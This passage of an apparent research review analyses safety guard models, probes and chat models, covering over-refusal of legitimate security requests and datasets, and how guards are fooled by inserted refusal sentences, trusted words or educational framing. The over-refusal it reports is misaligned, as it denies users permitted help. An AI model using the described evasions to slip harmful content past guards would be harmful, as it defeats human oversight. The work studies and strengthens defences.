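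Format can have a similar effect. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared detection on web pages in their original HTML and in Markdown, a simpler text format, with the full attack present in both. Switching to Markdown reduced recall by about 4 percentage points for attacks that openly told the model to ignore earlier instructions, but by 14 to 16 points for several less explicit kinds.

No published study appears to have tested mimicry against a corrected injection detector. Such a test would use attacks that resemble the harmless examples its makers added, and compare the results with those of the same detector before the correction. The closest evidence comes from Li and Liu, whose detector, InjecGuard, missed more attacks when they generated 2,000 harmless sentences instead of 500, but those were ordinary attacks that did not imitate the sentences. Li and Liu released their training data and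 code, so others could train both versions of InjecGuard and make the comparison.

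## Safety guards that treat refusal wording as a sign of safety

Guard models check an AI system's answers as well as its users' requests. An answer that refuses a harmful request is harmless, so recognizing refusal wording can help guards classify answers correctly. But an answer can include a refusal sentence and still provide the harmful content. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested whether guards mistake such answers for safe ones. They audited two training sets, added refusal sentences to harmful answers, measured the effect on nine guards and tried to repair seven of them. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3Guard, one of the guard families they tested.

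### Refusals in the training data

WildGuardMix, the dataset built for WildGuard, contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Each answer has one label for whether it refuses and another for whether it is harmful. GR-Train, the dataset used to train GuardReasoner, has the same two labels. GuardReasoner is a family of guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Answers to harmful prompts | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
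|---|---|---|
| Refuses, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Complies, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refuses, harmful | 0 | 114 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "harmless", as are all but 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train. The two counts overlap because *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) took 86,759 of GR-Train's 127,544 examples from WildGuard's training set.

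In GR-Train, refusals make up 0.6% of the harmful answers and 87% of the harmless ones. A classifier that only adds up log-odds would therefore give refusal a weight of about −5.1, enough to lower an answer's probability of harm from 98% to about 24%. In WildGuardMix, none of the harmful answers are refusals, so the weight would be minus infinity unless the classifier adjusted for zero counts.

This pattern comes from how researchers generate the answers. For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) sent prompts to several language models with an added instruction to refuse or comply. GPT-4 then labeled the answers, and the researchers re-sorted any that didn't match the intended label. This produces answers that refuse or comply throughout, but few that open with a refusal and then comply.

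Other developers also get refusals and harmful answers from different sources. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind Qwen3Guard, used base models, which have no safety training, to write harmful answers because safety-trained models rarely do. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had too few refusals for *Aegis2.0*, because the early Mistral model that wrote their answers had complied with many of the harmful requests. They used a different model, Gemma 2, to write 5,200 refusals.

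The audit counts labels rather than wording, which is a weakness. The refusal label describes a whole answer, and an answer that really refuses can hardly be harmful, so accurate labeling would produce a count near zero anyway. Showing that refusal wording predicts harmlessness would require counting the harmful answers that contain such wording. Feng and colleagues don't report that number, although the way the answers were generated suggests it is small.

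### What one added sentence did

Feng and colleagues chose three refusal sentences based on the most frequent refusal expressions in WildGuardMix. They inserted each one into harmful answers without changing anything else, so this is another example of additive evasion. They also inserted three control sentences: an announcement of the requested information, a generic remark about safety and an irrelevant fact.

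Their main measure is the detection failure rate. Let *H* be the set of harmful answers and *C* the three refusal sentences. Let *I<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) be 1 if the guard flags answer *x* but accepts it once sentence *c* is added, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{detection failure rate} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\,\max_{c \in C} I_c(x)$$

An answer counts as a failure if any of the three sentences gets it past the guard. The denominator includes harmful answers the guard had already missed, so the failure rate can't exceed the guard's ordinary recall.

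The table shows results for 282 harmful answers from WildGuard's test set, each with the sentence added at the beginning. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Guard | Training data | Recall, unaltered answers | Failure rate, refusal sentences | Failure rate, control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7) | WildGuardMix | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner (1) | GR-Train | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
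| GuardReasoner (8) | GR-Train | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1) | Undisclosed | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | Undisclosed | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6) | Undisclosed | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard (8) | Undisclosed | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| NemoGuard (8) | Aegis2.0 | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Reasoning (4) | Aegis2.0 | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

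WildGuard caught 190 of the 282 answers before the change. An attacker who could try all three sentences would get more than half of those 190 past it, reducing its recall to about 30%. For four of the nine guards, though, refusal sentences got answers past the guard at most about two percentage points more often than the controls did. Adding any sentence flips a few borderline verdicts, so there is little sign that these four guards respond to refusals in particular.

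The effect also appeared when the sentence came at the end of an answer. On the Aegis2.0 test set, WildGuard's failure rate was 54.82% with the sentence at the beginning and 59.39% with it at the end. The smaller Llama Guard 3's rate rose from 8.12% to 39.09%, which is about four-fifths of the harmful answers it had caught. Feng and colleagues ran the controls only at the beginning, so we don't know how many of these verdicts an irrelevant sentence at the end would have flipped.

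Smaller models were generally easier to fool. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard's failure rate averaged 6 to 7.5 percentage points higher across two test sets and three positions, though GuardReasoner and Llama Guard 3 each had one exception.

WildGuard also seems to respond to the idea of refusing and not just to individual words. Feng and colleagues tested it with fragments of two of the refusal sentences. A fragment that mentioned the request but refused nothing had no effect, partial refusals flipped 5% to 16% of verdicts, and the two complete sentences flipped 21% and 38%.

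Five of the guards also report whether an answer is a refusal. When a refusal sentence flipped WildGuard's verdict on harm, it also changed the refusal label in 62% of cases, compared with 19% for the larger Qwen3Guard. Mistaking the altered answer for a genuine refusal therefore explains only some of the failures.

### The repair and its false alarms

Feng and colleagues then tried to remove the trust without retraining the guards. They left out the two guards trained on Aegis2.0, which had little to repair. Guards of this kind contain many attention heads, which carry information between words, and neurons, which process the information at each word. The repair looks for the heads and neurons responsible for the mistake and switches them off:

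1. The researchers collected up to 300 cases in which a refusal sentence flipped a correct verdict, plus 150 ordinary refusals and compliances.
2. They gave every head and neuron an on/off switch and trained only the switches, leaving the guard's own weights unchanged. The components left on had to reproduce the guard's usual output on ordinary answers. The components switched off had to reproduce the mistakes by themselves.
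3. A penalty kept the second group small. The researchers then disabled that group permanently, which removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of each guard's components.

GuardReasoner's written reasoning varies from one answer to the next, so the researchers adapted this method for that family by comparing a refusal sentence that fooled the guard with one that did not.

The repair reduced the average failure rate on WildGuard's test set from 16.39% to 3.44%. It used only sentences at the beginning of answers, but it also worked for sentences in the middle and at the end. It worked on a separate dataset, BeaverTails, too, where the average fell from 17.00% to 4.00%. The repaired guard runs as fast as before, and finding the components takes a few hours on one graphics processor.

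Feng and colleagues conclude that the repair broadly preserves ordinary performance, since average F1 barely changed, from 75.26% to 74.96%. But average recall rose from 71.63% to 76.70%. If a guard catches more harm and its F1 stays the same, it must also be raising more false alarms. The number of false alarms follows from the published figures:

$$\text{false alarms} = \frac{2 \times \text{caught}}{F_1} - 2 \times \text{caught} - \text{missed}$$

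After the repair, for example, WildGuard caught 203 harmful answers and missed 79. Its F1 of 0.7632 therefore implies 47 false alarms. The table shows the same calculation for all seven guards.

| Guard | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | False alarms before, of 1,406 | False alarms after, of 1,406 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 37.72% | 2.85% | 29 | 47 |
| GuardReasoner (1) | 21.71% | 11.70% | 42 | 70 |
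| GuardReasoner (8) | 15.96% | 8.51% | 42 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1) | 18.09% | 0.35% | 79 | 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 6.38% | 0.35% | 37 | 90 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6) | 8.87% | 0.35% | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 6.03% | 0.00% | 69 | 72 |

Removing the guards' trust in refusal wording increased false alarms for every guard and by 55% overall, from 3.7% of harmless answers to 5.8%. On the Aegis2.0 test set, the overall rate rose from 16.4% to 21.3%. False alarms more than doubled for both sizes of Llama Guard 3.

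Some of the improvement may have come from the guards becoming stricter, since refusal wording is less likely to change the verdict of a guard that flags more of everything. Comparing the original and repaired guards at the same false alarm rate would show how much. Greater strictness is unlikely to explain much of WildGuard's improvement, because its failure rate fell by more than 90% while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.1% to 3.3%. It could explain a large part of Llama Guard 3's improvement.

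It isn't clear which harmless answers the repaired guards began to flag. Genuine refusals may be among them, because the five guards that label refusals recognized slightly fewer after the repair (96.9%, down from 98.9%). The disabled components probably had other useful functions too. When the researchers disabled only neurons in WildGuard, the refusal sentences stopped working entirely, but recall on unaltered answers fell from 67% to 30%.

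### Cautious language that refuses nothing

One of the control sentences, the generic remark about safety, gives a little evidence about how guards respond to policy prose (the language of rules, warnings and official notices). Adding it to the beginning of a harmful answer flipped between 0.71% and 4.61% of the verdicts, depending on the guard. Adding the irrelevant fact flipped between 0.71% and 4.96%. Each sentence flipped 0.71% of the verdicts in WildGuard, the guard that trusted refusals most.

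The Qwen3Guard models may be an exception. The safety remark got 11 of the 282 harmful answers past the larger model, while the irrelevant fact got only two past it, both among those 11. A gap this large would be unusual by chance, but it is less surprising given that it is the largest of nine. The three refusal sentences each flipped between 1 and 13 of the same model's verdicts, so a mention of safety worked about as well on it as some outright refusals.

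The effect of one short sentence is limited evidence that merely mentioning safety is not a strong trusted cue for most of these guards. We can't infer from this how they would treat a harmful answer written as a page of company policy, since the sentence changed neither the style nor the apparent purpose of the answer. In the spam studies, a few common words had little effect, but hundreds could get a message through.

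Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested another official-sounding cue on 11 general-purpose language models acting as safety judges. They showed each judge two copies of an answer, one with added text, and asked which was safer. The correct verdict was a tie. When the added text credited the answer to authoritative sources and cited a fake one, 10 of the 11 judges chose the altered copy less often than the original, by 2 to 48 percentage points. The other judge favored the altered copy by 2 points. When the researchers added a refusal sentence, nine of the judges favored the altered copy, by 39 to 97 points.

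The judges' preferences had less effect when the two answers came from different models. Adding the refusal sentence to all of one model's answers raised the share of comparisons it won by at most 15 percentage points, and adding the false citation never raised it. Claims of authority therefore don't seem to make the judges rate harmful content as safer, and may make some of them rate it as less safe. A false citation is only one form of official language, though, and neither this study nor the one by Feng and colleagues tested harmful content rewritten as policy.

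A stated purpose may hide harmful content from detectors better than a stated source does. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that when harmful answers were presented as educational or defensive material, three small general-purpose models missed between 31% and 81% of the ones they had previously detected. A classifier trained for the task missed only 1.5% of the ones it had detected.

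### Trusted words in users' requests

Guards can also trust particular words in a user's request. The study by Tasawong and colleagues, which found that appended words got some harmful prompts past WildGuard and NemoGuard, used a measure called local mutual information to choose those words. For a word *w* and a label *y*, it is

$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

The logarithm is large when the word makes the label much more likely than usual. Multiplying by *p*(*w*, *y*), the share of training data in which the word and label occur together, keeps rare words from dominating the list. The researchers took the 100 highest-scoring words for each label.

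They also randomly strung together up to 100 of the words associated with harm. These strings had no meaning, but both guards tended to flag them more often as they got longer. The shortcut therefore causes false alarms as well as missed harm.

The same thing seems to happen with real prompts. WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless prompts contain almost as many safe-associated words as WildGuard's training data. Its precision was 39.9% on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts contain about half as many. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark includes and how difficult the harmless ones are, so vocabulary can't explain the whole difference.

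Tasawong and colleagues reduced WildGuard's reliance on harm-associated words, which in effect corrected false alarms. Average precision over six benchmarks rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%, so the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard missed more than doubled. The correction weakened the detector by making it less sensitive to certain words, but it did not teach WildGuard to treat any new words as signs of safety. The missed prompts were ordinary benchmark prompts, not imitations of harmless text.

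### Did the training data create the trust?

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes a shortcut that the data make available from one that a guard uses. Feng and colleagues audited the data for the first and tested the guards for the second. The remaining question is whether the data led the guards to use the shortcut.

The failure rates suggest that training data affected how much guards relied on refusal wording. The three guards trained on the audited datasets had three of the four highest failure rates, and the two trained on Aegis2.0 had the lowest. For Aegis2.0, Ghosh and colleagues had asked for varied refusals, including ones that offered other help, explained the possible harm or steered the conversation elsewhere. A guard trained on such varied harmless answers may have less to gain from relying on particular wording.

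But the guards also differ in other ways. WildGuard started from a Mistral model. *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* (2025) says the smaller of the two guards trained on Aegis2.0 started from Google's Gemma 3. That guard also learned from written reasoning. The closest comparison is among the larger GuardReasoner, the larger Llama Guard 3 and NemoGuard, which all started from versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Refusal sentences beat the controls by 10.3 percentage points for GuardReasoner, 2.1 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.3 for NemoGuard. Later training must account for most of that spread, but it differed in method as well as data.

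The larger Qwen3Guard doesn't fit the explanation well. Qwen took harmful answers from base models, which is the kind of separation that Feng and colleagues blame, yet refusal sentences had little effect on the model. Qwen has not published counts of refusals by harm label, so its data may be less one-sided than its use of base models suggests.

NemoGuard, which NVIDIA has since renamed Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, was far less vulnerable than WildGuard in the study by Feng and colleagues, but in the study by Tasawong and colleagues it accepted far more of the harmful prompts with trusted words added. A guard that resists one trusted cue may therefore be vulnerable to another. NemoGuard accepted more of these prompts even though its training data were more balanced than WildGuard's. Its safe-associated words made up 28.8% of the average safe prompt and 24.8% of the average harmful one,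 whereas WildGuard's were more than three times as common in safe prompts as in harmful ones. An imbalance in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a guard will rely on it.

Guards' trust in refusal wording may not come only from their training data. Most of the general-purpose models that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested also favored answers with a refusal sentence. Developers build guards from models like these, so a guard could inherit some of the preference. A guard could also learn it from the labels it is trained on. GPT-4 labeled WildGuard's synthetic answers, and the GPT-4 model in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study had the strongest preference for refusal sentences of all 11 judges. A labeler with that preference might mark an answer that refuses and then complies as harmless. When Rao and colleagues checked a sample of GPT-4's labels, people agreed with 95%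 of the refusal labels but only 82% of the labels for harmful answers.

WildGuard's tendency to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety did not come from a correction for false alarms. Rao and colleagues corrected their data once, after an early classifier mislabeled some answers, mostly ones that complied but included caveats or warnings. They added 1,167 complex answers that complied and 1,167 that refused. Most of the prompts were harmless, so the added examples included few harmful answers in cautious language.

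Ghosh and colleagues came closer to correcting false alarms. Their human annotators had labeled whole conversations, so a refusal could be marked harmful because of the request before it. The researchers had three language models relabel the answers in such conversations. On answers in WildGuard's test set, the guard's F1 was 0.75 with the new labels and 0.51 without them, probably partly because the guard stopped flagging refusals. They also added the 5,200 refusals, nearly a third of the answers in their dataset. In a classifier that only adds up word scores, both changes would make refusal wording count more strongly as a sign of safety. Yet NemoGuard, trained on this dataset, barely reacted to refusal sentences.

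A controlled test would train the same model on data with and without refusals, then test both versions on harmful answers with refusal sentences added. Ghosh and colleagues trained their guard with and without the 5,200 refusals, but they compared the two versions only on ordinary test data. On their own test set, F1 for answers was 0.866 with the refusals and 0.876 without them.

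## Training guards on matched harmful and harmless examples

A guard is less likely to learn that a phrase signals harmlessness if the phrase is equally common in its harmful and harmless training examples. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, applied this idea to a classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man", because "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The researchers added 4,620 harmless passages containing overrepresented identity terms, enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples down to the average for the whole dataset. On test sentences that differed only in the identity term, the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate shrank by 29%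 in total. Adding the same number of random passages didn't shrink them. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. For missed abuse, the researchers mainly measured how much the rate varied between terms, and that variation fell by 16%. The added passages came from Wikipedia articles, so the method added encyclopedic prose only to the harmless examples, even as it balanced the identity terms. The researchers didn't test abusive comments written to resemble those passages.

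### How HaloGuard builds its pairs

Dixon and colleagues balanced individual words. A matched pair is a harmful and a harmless training example that share a topic and vocabulary and differ in intent. The company Astroware built HaloGuard, an open guard model for users' prompts released in July 2026, around such pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes how a written policy produces them:

1. The policy covers 29 areas of harm and 17 areas of ordinary use, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists words that it shares with legitimate uses, and the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, these include fire investigation and fire science education.
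2. A language model writes a harmful prompt and its harmless twin together. Both imitate the length, tone and vocabulary of a real prompt.
3. The twin keeps the topic and the sensitive words but has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as legal, historical, journalistic or clinical.
4. Automated checks look for wrong labels and rewrite or reject harmless prompts that have drifted into harmful instructions.

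The two prompts in a pair should differ only in intent, but a guard's only input is the text, so that difference has to appear in the wording. HaloGuard's harmless twins are written from the viewpoint of a defender or a scholar. If harmful prompts were never written that way, the guard could replace one shortcut with another by learning to treat that viewpoint as a sign that a prompt is harmless.

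Astroware applies the same framings to both harmful and harmless prompts. It uses more than 60, including role-play, claims of authorization and educational or research pretexts, and 74,419 records in its source data have at least one. A change of format, such as an encoding or a code block, appears in 210,396 records, and 25,558 records have both. The company doesn't report how evenly each framing is split between harmful and harmless prompts.

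For an early multilingual version, Astroware translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The company then translated both halves of each pair, which reduced the problem but didn't end it. In multilingual tests, the smaller HaloGuard model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English.

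Astroware attributes this to a shortage of harmful training examples in those two groups, where they make up 28.7% and 30.1% of the data. Its figures don't support that explanation, because the share is even lower for the European and Semitic group (26.7%), where the guard flagged only 16.2% of harmless prompts. Something other than the mix of labels must explain much of the difference, perhaps the quality of the translations or how well the underlying model handles each language.

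The company also warns that "over-representing one safe style creates new shortcuts". To avoid this, it samples separately by policy area, source, format and language, so that no single kind of harmless prompt dominates. But its sources also include 7,685 examples collected to fix particular false alarms, and it doesn't say whether these have harmful counterparts. If they don't, they are the kind of one-sided correction the dataset was designed to avoid.

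### What HaloGuard's scores can establish

The finished dataset contains 1,259,451 prompts, of which 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17.2% are ordinary requests. If a sensitive word were equally common in the first two groups and absent from the third, a classifier that only adds up word scores would give it a weight of about +0.3. The word would then be weak evidence of harm, not a sign that a prompt is safe.

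The number of pairs is less clear. Astroware counts 155,769 harmless twins in its source data, which would make 311,538 paired records if each twin had its own harmful partner. But only 231,231 records are marked as half of a pair, enough for about 116,000 pairs. Some twins may share a partner or lack the mark.

HaloGuard comes in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller model has an F1 score of 90.9, a false positive rate of 4.3% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. The best competing open guard in the comparison, with 7 billion parameters, scores 87.0 on F1. The larger HaloGuard scores about 92, but Astroware gives two sets of error rates for it. One has 4.7% false positives and 7.7% false negatives, and the other has 3.5% and 9.6%.

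These are Astroware's measurements of its own product. The company also reviewed 1,420 of the guard's errors and concluded that 77% of the apparently missed harm was harmless material the benchmarks had mislabeled. Correcting for this lowers the smaller model's false negative rate to 3.1%. Some of the examples are convincing, such as a request for a joke about men that a benchmark had labeled harmful. But the company judged the errors by its own policy, which it had also trained the guard to follow.

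The comparison with other guards may also favor HaloGuard. Astroware used real prompts from the training portions of WildGuard's dataset, ToxicChat and two versions of Aegis as style examples, and four of the seven benchmarks are test sets from those same collections. The larger model's biggest leads are on two of them, ToxicChat and WildGuard's test set. None of the seven focuses on false alarms over harmless prompts with alarming words. The benchmark XSTest does, but it went into the training data, so it could not serve as an independent test.

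The most serious gap is that Astroware didn't isolate the effect of the pairs by training the same model on the same amount of data without them. The good scores could therefore owe as much to the underlying Qwen3.5 model, the imitation of real prompts or the size of the dataset. Astroware also reports no test with harmful prompts written to resemble the harmless examples. It runs a continuing contest in which outsiders attack the guard, and adds their successful attacks to its training data, but it hasn't yet published how much the guard has improved.

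Developers have more experience using pairs for testing than for training. *Membrane* (2026) describes comparing harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones as the established way to measure needless refusals. The best evidence that pairs also help in training comes from *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which includes the kind of ablation that HaloGuard lacks, though it studies a chat model's own refusals instead of a separate guard. Both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution, but the harmless one asks for a factual explanation and the harmful one asks the model to advocate or persuade. Adding the pairs sharply reduced needless refusals, with or without another training component, while the refusal rate for harmful prompts stayed high. An extra step to verify the pairs brought no significant further improvement.

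### Harmless examples made from refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) start from harmful requests already in the training data. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "create a video" and "can you help me". A chat model that learns to refuse the whole request may also learn to refuse those parts, which the researchers call refusal triggers. To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request to remove the harm and keep everything else, then checked that GPT-4o would answer the result.

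They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had no prior safety training, using only harmful requests paired with refusals. The model then refused all the triggers, up from 4% before. It even refused 96% of loose paraphrases that kept little more than the general subject.

The remedy is to train on the triggers as harmless examples with helpful answers. The same wording then appears in both harmful and harmless examples, much as it does in HaloGuard's pairs. The researchers compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a common source of harmless training data. The table shows needless refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, and compliance with harmful requests from SORRY-Bench.

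| Model and training method | Needless refusals, general examples | Needless refusals, trigger examples | Harmful compliance, general examples | Harmful compliance, trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | 99.85% | 59.21% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | 99.55% | 51.55% | 0.45% | 4.85% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning with a prefilled opening | 99.85% | 55.34% | 18.22% | 25.11% |
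| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 98.48% | 57.09% | 8.22% | 25.33% |

The trigger examples reduced needless refusals by 41 to 48 percentage points, even though there were far fewer of them than general examples. The effect was even larger on prompts unrelated to safety. Llama 3 refused 96% of grade-school math problems after fine-tuning with general examples, but only 1% after fine-tuning with trigger examples.

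But harmful compliance rose in all four cases, and it tripled under reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues write that their method also reduces needless refusals below the level before safety training, but this is true in only two of the twenty comparisons they report. On OR-Bench, the original Llama 3 refused 16.83% of the harmless prompts, so even the better result is more than three times that rate.

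Closer matching seems to reduce safety somewhat. When the researchers replaced the triggers with looser paraphrases, Llama 3's needless refusals on a set of ordinary conversations rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while harmful compliance fell from 8% to about 4%. Li and Liu saw a similar tradeoff with InjecGuard, but only after generating too many harmless sentences. The triggers also appear in harmful examples, so training is unlikely to have taught the models to treat them as signs of safety. More likely, it weakened their general tendency to refuse, which had also been stopping some harmful requests. The researchers didn't test this with harmful requests written to imitate the trigger examples.

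Their measurements are also crude, because they counted any answer containing a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot" as a refusal. An answer that apologizes and then complies therefore counts as a refusal, which is the same mistake WildGuard made with altered answers. A vague, useless reply to a harmful request counts as compliance if it comes without such a phrase.

### Probes that count words

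Matching matters at least as much for probes, the small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes in the usual way, on harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they detected between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other collections, depending on the model and training data.

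The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless and kept the sentence structure. Probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these edited requests. When GPT-4o reworded the edited requests, the probes in that test classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing of requests in a particular collection, which explains both the false alarms on harmless requests with familiar phrasing and the missed harm in unfamiliar phrasing. A naive Bayes classifier that used only words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original collections, so high accuracy there was no evidence that the probes recognized intent.

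Removing telltale words had an even larger effect in *The Illusion of Intent*, where probes then ranked harmful and harmless prompts almost backwards. The study found further weaknesses when it tested probes on harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary. New probes trained on matched pairs did substantially better on same-vocabulary prompts, but this was only a pilot. Probes for other behaviors seem less fragile. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Their AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points after text that gave the behavior away was filtered out.

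He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, doubt that better data alone will solve the problem. They note that Cunningham and colleagues had already trained probes on plenty of harmless scientific text, and the probes still raised false alarms on technical terms. They blame the way a probe combines its evidence. A probe gives each token a score and averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens. In the earlier method, the highest-scoring windows dominated training, so one alarming term could decide the verdict. The new method averages the *K* highest windows:

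$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in T_K} \bar{z}_t$$

Here *z̄<sub>t</sub>* is the average score of the window ending at token *t*, and *T<sub>K</sub>* is the set of the *K* highest-scoring windows. The researchers found that *K* = 8 worked better than 4 or 16. They also penalized uneven scores within harmless training conversations to discourage sudden spikes.

A single sustained stretch of suspicious text can meet this requirement. A new window starts at every token, so eight windows can cover as few as 23 consecutive tokens.

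With false alarms held at 1%, the method caught 35.55% more harmful conversations than strong earlier probes did. On AUROC restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, it beat the earlier method of Cunningham and colleagues by 14 to 20 points in biology but only 2 to 3 points in chemistry. The researchers had built the chemistry training data in pairs, generating a harmful and a harmless request from each combination of policy rule, persona and situation. This pairing may already have reduced the reliance on keywords, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

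Biological keywords still misled the detectors. He and colleagues wrote 448 plainly harmless prompts that used biological terms in contexts such as crossword clues and typo corrections. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these than on the main biology tests. The new method beat the earlier one by only 1.5 and 2.7 AUROC points on the two models tested. Most probes also mistook strategy questions about a virus-spreading game for real threats.

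HaloGuard, by contrast, splits long prompts into overlapping windows and flags the whole prompt if any window looks harmful, like the spam filter that Jorgensen and colleagues built. Every extra window is another chance for a false alarm. Averaging several windows reduces those false alarms but may miss harm that is brief or spread thin. An attacker who knew about the method that He and colleagues used might dilute the evidence with harmless text, a risk they acknowledge but didn't test.

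### Identical requests from different people

Matching works only if the harmful and harmless prompts differ. A security professional and a criminal may use the same words to ask how a particular attack works, and the training set would then contain the same prompt twice with opposite labels.

Suppose *N* people send the same text, and a share *q* of them intend harm. A guard that sees only the text cannot tell them apart. Flagging the text produces *N*(1 − *q*) false alarms, and accepting it lets through *Nq* harmful requests. If 20 of 1,000 senders are malicious, the guard can either turn away 980 legitimate users or let 20 malicious requests through. Flagging the text at random some of the time would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

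Training on both copies wouldn't help. The guard would learn that the text is harmful half the time, because the dataset contains one harmful and one harmless copy. In this example, the text is actually harmful 2% of the time.

HaloGuard bases its verdict on the user's prompt alone, so it cannot verify that a user is authorized. Its policy permits authorized security testing, but anyone can type a claim of authorization. Astroware put such claims on both harmful and harmless examples so that the guard would learn to ignore them. Ignoring them is right, but it means that a tester who really is authorized gains nothing by saying so. To treat that tester differently from an impostor who sends the same words, a system needs information from outside the text, such as a verified identity.

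## Defensive-security requests: wording, blocking and verified access

Security professionals constantly trigger false alarms because they have to discuss the same tools and weaknesses as attackers. A detector that treated defensive wording as a sign of safety would spare them many of these alarms, but attackers could copy that wording. A study of real requests from defenders found little sign that such wording was treated this way.

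### Requests from a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, US student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from the competition and AI models' answers to them. Every request had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was a false alarm. The study appeared in March 2026, but its models date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Together they refused 291 requests, or 12.2%.

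The researchers searched the requests for eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", and for claims of authorization, such as a statement that the student belonged to a defending team. Requests containing the attack words were refused more often, and so were requests claiming authorization.

| Feature of the request | Refused, with the feature | Refused, without it |
|---|---|---|
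| Attack-related word | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Claim of authorization | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claim of authorization, among requests with an attack-related word | 50.0% | 28.7% |

In a follow-up test, a language model removed the claim of authorization from refused requests and kept the technical task. The refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

These results suggest that defensive language does not simply act as a trusted cue, which would move the verdict toward harmless. The odds of refusal were about 2.1 times as high with a claim of authorization as without one, a weight of about +0.75 toward refusal on the log-odds scale. Other defensive language didn't help much either. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (configuring it to resist attack), the highest rate of any task. They refused no requests about analyzing logs.

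Campbell and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A justification may mark a request as sensitive, or models may have learned that people often invent authorization when they attempt a jailbreak (getting around a model's safeguards). If the second reason is right, what the models learned had some basis, since Anthropic reported in November 2025 that real attackers had posed as defensive testers.

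### Small groups and rough labels

The comparisons are mostly observational. The study calls the requests without attack-related words semantically equivalent to the others, but the researchers didn't match them in pairs. A student who mentions an exploit is probably asking for something different from a student who doesn't, and the models may have responded to that difference.

Some of the groups are also small. If *n* requests contained an attack-related word, the published rates and the total of 291 refusals give

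$$n = \frac{291 - 0.112 \times 2390}{0.305 - 0.112} \approx 121$$

So only about 5% of the requests contained one of the eleven words, and the models refused about 37 of those. The other 254 or so refusals, 87% of the total, were for requests that contained none of them. By the same arithmetic, the 50% refusal rate for requests with both an attack-related word and a claim of authorization is based on about ten requests, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 80%.

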